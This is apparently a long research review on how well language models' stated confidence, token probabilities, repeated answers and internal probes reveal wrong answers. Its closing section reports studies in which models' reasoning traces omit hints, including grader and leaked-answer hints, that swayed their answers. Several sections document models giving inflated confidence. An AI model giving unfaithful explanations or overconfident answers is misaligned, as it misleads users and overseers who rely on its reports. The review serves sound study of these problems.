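In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models, including the 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on work that resembles an analyst's. Sánchez wrote a folder of invented financial documents, such as credit memos, committee minutes and quarterly reports, and 41 questions that required connecting facts from several of them. The models searched the files with ordinary software tools, then submitted an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had used. Each model answered each question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with all the documents.

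With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but 82.9% of the answers were right. With the full folder, it gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.4, and 81.4% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Among its answers with a confidence of at least 90, confidence averaged 94.5 and 94.8% were right with only the relevant documents. With the full folder, confidence averaged 93.5 and 88.9% were right.

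The table shows how a simple flag would have worked on the same data if any confidence below 90 counted as a warning. The counts are calculated from Sánchez's figures and leave out a few Claude answers that had no stated confidence.

| Model and folder | Answers | Wrong answers | Flagged answers | Flagged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 123 | 13 | 26 | 8 |
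| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 118 | 23 | 37 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 123 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 123 | 26 | 5 | 4 |

A reader who checked only Claude's flagged answers would have found about 60% of its errors by checking between a fifth and a third of its work. Using the same rule, the reader would have found none of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in the small folder and four of 26 in the full one. A higher cut-off might have separated GPT-5.6 Sol's right and wrong answers somewhat better, but a user who sees 98 beside nearly every answer can learn little from the scores about which ones are wrong.

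The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably smaller than it looks. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". A matcher that accepted such variants changed 46 verdicts across the six models from wrong to right, and Sánchez judged two of the 41 questions defective. These grading mistakes exaggerate overconfidence, because a right answer with a confidence of 98 is counted as a confident error. With the full folder, 72% of all six models' wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80, but this fell to about half under a provisional regrading. Meyer and colleagues found a similar problem in their trivia questions, where seven right answers were marked wrong because of errors in the standard answer key. Correcting the key made both models look much better calibrated.

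### Confidence changes too little with difficulty

Models are most overconfident on the kinds of questions they are most likely to get wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 older models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

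Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only the difficulty changes. They told models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true probability for any guess. The models were overconfident with a one-year margin, stating 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%, and underconfident with a 20-year margin, stating 80.5% when it was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

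Models that reason before answering did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for other models. This is a strong result in favour of stated confidence, but the task is unusual because the model is told outright what makes each question hard.

On other tasks the clues are harder to see. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models judged writers' ages from their writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 62, far below the 98 it gave for financial documents, so its confidence did vary with the task. Within the age task, though, the correlation between its confidence and being right was about zero (−0.015). The correlation was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12) and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench, which means Gemini was slightly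 more confident when it was wrong.

Newer models show signs of less inflated confidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models to distinguish photographs of faces from AI-made versions. Models from June 2026 gave inflated confidence, and the leading July models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, improved on them. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the more inflated confidence of the two in Sánchez's audit, so a good record on one task does not always carry over to another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* also found that overconfidence depended more on the task than on the model. Among the specialised models it tested, which choose between fixed options, the set of questions accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%.

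### Forecasting success on open problems

A model can also state its confidence before it starts work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success and then spent almost three weeks working on them. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or because the statement was faulty.

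The model's forecasts of success on the remaining 87 problems averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), all new theorems with proofs that a computer checked. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem.

The model's forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems than for estimating its chance of solving them. Their AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 5% of the problems to which it gave a probability of 50% to 69%, 18% of those at 70% to 79%, and three of the eight at 80% to 89%. It failed on the only one at 90%. A mathematician with time for only some of the problems would have done well to start with those given the highest probabilities.

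The design explains part of the overconfidence. The model chose the problems using its own estimates, which favours problems whose estimates are too high. The list also contains no forecasts below 50%, so it cannot show whether the model would give hopeless problems a low chance. The forecasts also don't measure how reliable a finished answer is, since a model that overestimates its chance of finding a proof might still report at the end that it has not found one.

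### A bias towards the model's own answers

Part of the overconfidence in finished answers comes from the chat format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its options as the answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's. The models rated the same answer more likely to be right when it was in their own turn, by an average of 18 percentage points when they replied with a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase, which the researchers converted to a number. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

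The researchers went through all four options of each question in this way. Since only one can be right, the four probabilities should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between about 200% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's answers, the total was still between 135% and 243%.

Models were less confident in their answers when those answers were presented as the user's, even though chat models tend to agree with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence improved calibration in every model tested, with no retraining. It is less certain how much this helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. If confidence fell equally for both,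 calibration would improve but discrimination would stay the same. The fall was not entirely uniform, since one group of wrong answers received almost no confidence as the user's but up to 60% as the model's. However, the study did not measure AUROC, which would show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran's study suggests a broader reason why confidence and correctness don't always match. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose between passing it on to a user and replying "I don't know". The earlier rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

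Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate, though an imprecise one, of whether the answer is right. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that do not reason before answering, by removing from their confidence ratings everything the ratings shared with the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. Those probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did. What remained of the ratings still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to measure, in part, how ready a model is to stand by its answer. ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was a real case would be an example of such readiness without knowledge.

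### Training for calibration

If stated confidence is poor because models weren't trained to state it accurately, better training might fix it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains why the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, should produce overconfidence. If one option has a 60% chance of being right and every other option is less likely, always choosing it gives the highest average reward. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for that option towards 100%.

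*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which the model states a confidence with its answer and the reward depends on both. Take the Brier score as the penalty for bad confidence. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average for correctness, and if the model states p as its confidence, it loses p(1 − p). The expected reward is

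p − p(1 − p) = p²

Any other stated confidence would get a lower reward. The reward also grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Because p² is never negative, the model has no reason to stop answering. In *KARL*, the model did stop answering when wrong answers lost a point.

There is encouraging evidence from one commercial system, Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options and attaches a probability to each. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev gave at least 90% to 877 of its 1,273 answers, and only 15 of those were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.90. A version of GPT-6 Luna for the same kind of decision did about as well, with 26 errors in 979 answers at that level. These probabilities come directly from the model and are not numbers it writes in a reply. Jev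 was trained with a form of reinforcement learning aimed at calibrated decisions, but its developer has not published the details, and without a version that skipped this training, nobody can say how much it contributed.

The Qwen3-8B experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues showed that better calibration does not guarantee better warnings. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) studied what a model learns when the training does work. They had ten small open models answer multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. They defined a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained the model to predict that accuracy before answering, and read the prediction from its internal activity.

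Before training, the confidence scores the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence measured from inside the models had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. The different measures mean the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement appeared in every model and every set of questions.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, how consistently the model answers. With M options and H for the entropy (the spread) of the probabilities the model gives them,

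consistency = 1 − H / log M

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it always picks the same option. It does not depend on which option is right. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 97% if the favourite is right and 1% if it is wrong, but its consistency is about 0.88 either way.

On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on new arithmetic problems similar to those it had trained on. On unfamiliar medical topics, its predictions followed consistency (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81), even though it had trained on other medical questions. It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it nearly always chose the same wrong option. The predictions of models trained on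 arithmetic also followed consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine.

This is probably because training can teach a model where it tends to fail only on the kinds of question it was trained on. On other questions, the best available signal is how consistently the model gives the same answer. This signal is useful because a model that hasn't learned the answer tends to vary its guesses, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. But a model can learn a mistake from its training text as firmly as a fact. It will then give the same wrong answer every time, and confidence based on consistency will be high. Such errors are not rare. In the trivia study, Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors all three times, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its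 eight, including a false account of where ambulances came from.

The experiment by Yax and colleagues covers only small models that answer immediately, and a model that reasons first might catch some of these mistakes. The result also suggests that calibration training on marked answers to cardiology questions could make a hospital's cardiology model less confident in some of its firm mistakes. But the developer of a general chatbot cannot collect marked answers for everything people might ask.

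## Can repeated answers or a model's internal activity reveal an error?

A developer can look for signs of error without asking the model how confident it is, by measuring how probable each word of the answer was, how much the answer changes when the model tries again, or what happens inside the network as it writes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, most of which use one of these methods, and grouped them by the access they need. Some need only text, so anyone who can query a chatbot can use them. Some also need the model's probabilities, which a company may or may not release. The rest need the model's internal activity, which only its developer can see unless the model can be downloaded.

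### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, usually from among the likeliest. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A long answer multiplies more numbers below 1, so it comes out as improbable whatever it says. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms over the N tokens of the answer:

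score = (1/N) × Σ ln P(token_i)

The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to work out the probabilities anyway. But it doesn't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the capital of France as an example. A model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each answer then has a fairly low probability, although all three name the same city.

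False text can also be highly probable. In a made-up legal citation, the model can give a high probability to everything that follows the standard pattern, so the average probability stays high despite the few improbable digits. A popular misconception can have a high probability throughout because the training text repeats it.

The signal works much better on short answers than on long ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this score called perplexity on two Llama models. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.90 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for the 70-billion-parameter one. It fell to 0.76 and 0.71 when the task was to pick out the invented names and dates in answers several paragraphs long, and to about 0.65 for both models on long medical answers.

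### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several more times. In SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a checker then tests whether the new answers support or contradict each sentence of the first. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) explains the premise that a model will repeat a well-grounded statement but vary an invented one. The method needs only text, but it scores whole sentences, so it can't show which part of a sentence is wrong.

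Semantic entropy turns the same idea into a single number for a question. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times with the usual randomness. It also answers once with almost no randomness, and this is the answer to be judged.
2. A second model sorts the ten answers by meaning. It compares each new answer with one from every existing group and asks whether each implies the other, given the question. If both do, the answer joins that group. If it fits nowhere, it starts a new one.
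3. The developer computes the entropy of the groups.

With P(c) for the share of probability that falls to group c, the formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

In the standard version, P(c) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in the group. In the "discrete" version, it is the fraction of the ten answers that are in the group, so the method works even on a chatbot that returns only text. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

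Suppose five of the ten answers have one meaning, three have another and two have a third. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the entropy is 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The maximum for ten answers is 2.30, reached when every answer has a different meaning. If all ten answers have the same meaning but are worded in ten different ways, the entropy is 0, whereas an entropy computed on their exact wording would be 2.30.

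Ten identical answers also give 0, even if all of them are false. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The method misses misconceptions that the model learned from its training text, as did the trained confidence that Yax and colleagues studied.

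The grouping step can also make a correct answer look uncertain. A model asked when BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The second model put these answers in separate groups because a year doesn't imply a day, so a correct answer received a high entropy.

In the original tests, which used five sets of questions and six models that are now old, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on wording. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model then wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Regenerating the whole biography would not have worked, because a new version might cover someone's family where the old one covered their job.

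Later results vary widely. Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 for semantic entropy on trivia with the smaller Llama model, but 0.72 on long answers. Li and colleagues measured only 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering with four newer models. Their test was less favourable because it used five repeated answers instead of ten and included some multiple-choice questions. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) tested a related measure, Semantic Energy, on two models. Semantic Energy scored 0.87 on one model but 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on Gemma-4-26B.

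Repeated answers also take a lot of computation, because the model must generate several extra responses to every question, and semantic entropy requires comparing them. Li and colleagues found that this extra computation didn't reliably improve detection, since measures that need little computation and only a single answer often did as well.

### How a familiar name can produce a fabrication

As a model processes text, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's researchers broke down the activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a person's name or a medical condition, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. They described the results in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research series.

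One group of features, active by default whenever a user asks the model something, pushes it to reply that it can't answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it had no record of such a person. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened that response. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features linked to Jordan activated others that represent known people and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features.

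To test this account, the researchers changed the activations directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model's replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

The same mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known" features, which held back the "can't answer" features even though the model could not name one of his papers. The model then produced a plausible title instead of declining.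 When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

On this account, the switch responds to whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact requested. That would make questions about obscure details of well-known people especially risky. But the evidence comes from a few prompts on one model, and some interventions failed. For example, boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the activations by much more than their normal range to get interesting effects, and they conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

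### Catching invented names as the model writes

A developer can use activations as a warning without working out the mechanism. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from answers already marked right or wrong. In its simplest form it gives each activation in the list h a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

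Training finds the weights w that best separate the wrong answers from the right ones. The trained probe needs only one answer and very little computation, but it also needs access to the model's activations.

Obeso and colleagues built probes that score every token of a long answer as the model writes it, so an interface could highlight a doubtful name as soon as it appears. They wrote prompts that invite detailed answers about science, famous people, research literature and court cases, and collected about 25,000 answers from five models. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates and citations, searched the web for each, and labelled an item as invented if it found no support. The probe's score for an item is the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in only part of the item, such as the last two digits of a date.

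The table gives their AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Training the stronger probe also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model, which can slightly change what the model writes.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, not used in training | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
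| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems, not used in training | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The mathematics result is surprising because the probes were trained on invented names, which wrong solutions usually don't contain. It suggests that the probes detect something more general about errors.

The stronger probe caught 72% of the invented items in long factual answers when its cut-off was set to falsely flag 10% of the genuine ones. In an answer with 100 names and dates, five of them invented, the probe would flag three or four of the invented ones and nine or ten genuine ones. A careful reader would have about 13 items to look up instead of 100, but most of the flags would be false alarms.

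The probe can also make the model abstain by stopping an answer as soon as a token's score gets too high. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B without the probe attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, the remaining answers were more accurate, but a worthwhile cut in errors meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes aren't reliable enough for practical use.

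The labels are imperfect, which also limits the results. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items.

The method is weakest on statements that connect real things in a false way. Karpathy and the ImageNet paper both exist, so that answer contains no invented name to flag. *In re Rimstat*, which was misused in *Mata*, is also a real case. The probes weren't designed to catch these errors, but they may catch some, because the labelling sometimes marked a whole phrase when the error lay in the connection.

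### The best figures of 2026

Several studies from 2026 report even higher scores. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for simple probes on three models and three test sets, using the best layer for each combination. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* reports that its best detector, which uses internal signals, achieved an average AUROC above 0.90 on Gemma-4-26B across five sets of questions.

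A near-perfect score for an error detector is a reason for suspicion. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probes with an AUROC of at least 0.997 in one setting, where methods based on repeated answers did no better than chance. But a simple measure from the network's first block, where the model has barely begun to process the text, also scored 0.87 to 0.94 in that setting. The right and wrong texts probably differed in some superficial way that a detector could use without detecting errors.

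Li and colleagues' comparison is more sober because they ran every detector on the same answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over eight sets of questions. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a simple probe.

| Signal | Access needed | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
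| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SAPLMA probe | Activations | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The best probe for each model scored between 0.78 and 0.82. Other probes did worse than perplexity, so access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. Scores also varied widely by task. The best detectors reached 0.88 to 0.93 when models had to call software tools correctly, but none got above 0.70 on summaries of news articles.

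The comparison favours probes in one respect, because Li and colleagues tested them only on familiar kinds of question. They trained the probes on 60% of each set and tested them on another 20% of the same set. Perplexity, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy need no training.

### What happens on new subjects

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to test how well they work on data unlike their training data. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the most doubtful answers first. The ratio is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random one.

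For Llama-3.1-8B on short answers, a SAPLMA probe scored 0.63 on new questions from the dataset it was trained on. It scored 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and about 0.33 after training only on other kinds of task, such as summarising. The probability of the answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases. Only one probing method beat that baseline in any unfamiliar setting for short answers across two models, and it did so in one setting, by 0.02.

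On long answers and summaries, the same probe scored 0.32 on familiar material and between 0.03 and 0.12 on unfamiliar material. The probability baseline scored about zero there. Some of the probe's drop comes from the automatic measure of quality. When a language model judged the answers instead, the probe's score on unfamiliar long texts was up to 42% of its score on familiar ones, which is better but still weak.

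Stacey and colleagues also tested the method of Obeso and colleagues. It scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones, the latter no better than chance. Differences between the tests may explain why the method did so much worse here than on medical answers. Two of the three sets of long answers are news summaries, where the usual error is to contradict the article. Obeso and colleagues designed their probes to catch invented names, and say the probes don't target contradictions of a supplied text.

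Probes trained directly on a new subject work reasonably well, so the activations still contain information about errors there. How the activations relate to correctness seems to change between subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) supports this with evidence from single units in the network. It trained detectors on six areas of knowledge in five models, tested each on every area, and found that different areas involve largely different units.

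One remedy is to trust the probe less as the questions become less familiar. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each question lay from the training data and gradually shifted the weight from the probe to the plain probability as that distance grew. On short answers from Llama, this combination scored 0.66 on familiar questions and at least 0.57 on others. It didn't help with long answers, where there was no good baseline to fall back on.

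### Probing one model with another

A probe trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's because each network arranges its activations differently. *CHORD* (2026) tested this with three models of about 8 billion parameters, and detectors that worked well on their own model performed close to chance on the others.

Researchers can, however, give the finished text to a second model and probe that model instead. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe's AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when the probed model read another model's answers. The method in *Grounding Probes* (2026) builds on this and needs no access to the system that wrote the text, so an outside company could use an open model to screen a closed model's answers.

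Its probes are designed to detect statements that a supplied source doesn't support. They reached an AUROC of 0.894, or 0.924 when combined with another signal. These scores are partly due to mixing tasks and models with different error rates, since a detector can score higher by recognising the kind of task. When AUROC is calculated separately for each task and then averaged, the figures are 0.859 and 0.901. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on a different set of questions, but did less well on dialogue and summaries.

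A second model has its own gaps in knowledge. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the text contained correct facts that the smaller model reading it had never learned.

### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined whether a model's stated confidence reflects any sign of likely error that a probe can detect. They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and took the share of correct answers as its accuracy on that question. They then trained one probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict the confidence the model states when asked how likely it is to succeed.

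Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But they relied on different patterns of activity. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two probes, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so a change in activity that raises stated confidence has almost no effect on the estimate of accuracy.

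Miao and Ungar also measured how average activations differed between high and low confidence, and compared this with the difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its chances of solving a problem, the two differences pointed in slightly similar directions, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, they pointed in opposing directions, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so writing out the solution can't have caused the change.

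They then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's confidence rating. They did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the "confidence" direction to the activations while the model writes its rating, to push the rating up or down. For each question, they took a target rating from the accuracy probe and chose the amount of steering that would produce it on average. On a set of mathematics problems, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

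Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because the model fails to express information it already has. The calibration results support this for small models and questions with clear answers. But the corrected rating can't carry more information about errors than the probe that sets its target, and a developer with that probe could display its estimate instead. The probe also makes its estimate before the model answers. If the model gets a question right half the time, its rating should be 50% every time, so the user learns that the question is risky but not whether this particular answer is wrong.

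### Teaching a model to report its own record

Steering needs access to activations and a separate run for the rating. Training the model to state a useful confidence rating in its reply would be simpler. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, in a preregistered study. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model gave nearly every answer its maximum confidence, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. On the same questions, the spread of its probabilities for the first token had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best probe had one of 0.837.

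For training, the model answered 2,000 other questions ten times each. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and trained the model to state that confidence with its most frequent answer. The plan included only the 1,107 questions on which the most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

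The training failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the preregistered rules required the project to stop. The filter caused the failure. It had removed the questions that the model got wrong, and with them almost every example of low confidence, so the model learned to report 95% confidence regardless of the question.

Cacioli then ran an unplanned second experiment with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But accuracy still fell, to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the ratings.

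Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-answer record and says the trained model recovers most of that signal with a tenth of the computation. The comparison is misleading, because the record is the number of the ten answers that match the answer key. A deployed system has no key and can measure only whether the answers agree. A model that gives the same false answer ten times scores zero on Cacioli's count, even though its answers agree perfectly.

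The trained rating also carried over poorly to other material. Its AUROC was 0.616, up from 0.535, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge not used in training.

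## Does a model's explanation show when its answer is wrong?

An explanation contains much more information than a confidence rating, so it can reveal a wrong answer in more ways. It could contain a true statement that the answer was a guess or came from an unreliable source, or an error that a reader can find, such as a false claim, a bad inference or a contradiction. Its style could also differ from that of explanations for right answers, for example by being longer or more hedged. Readers need some such difference because Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

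### Explanations that describe a different process

An explanation can show that an answer was a guess only if it is faithful to how the model reached that answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to familiar names, also compared some of the model's explanations with how it reached its answers.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

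The explanation was unfaithful, but the answer of 95 was correct, and the method described in the explanation would have given the same result. An unfaithful explanation is therefore not in itself a sign that the answer is wrong.

The researchers also compared an easy calculation with a hard one. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal activity. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. If they included a possible answer in the prompt, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that led to it. A faithful explanation would have shown that the result was a guess or had come from the prompt. However, the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they could have missed a calculation.

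### Do models mention the hint that misled them?

In most tests of faithfulness, experimenters plant a hint in the question, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the written reasoning mentions it, all without looking inside the model. Turpin and colleagues showed this way in 2023 that a suggested answer could influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length.

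In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. All the hints for a question favoured the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that were put into words. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning trace showed that the answer depended on the hint.

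It did in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The table shows the results for each hint and adds a second method of judging, which searched the traces for telltale words and passed only those without any to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to the second method |
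|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gave this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's view. The second method counts any trace that mentions this view, while in the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer relied on it. Many traces probably mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as independently reasoned. A reader of such a trace would see the professor's view but would not learn that it led to the wrong answer.

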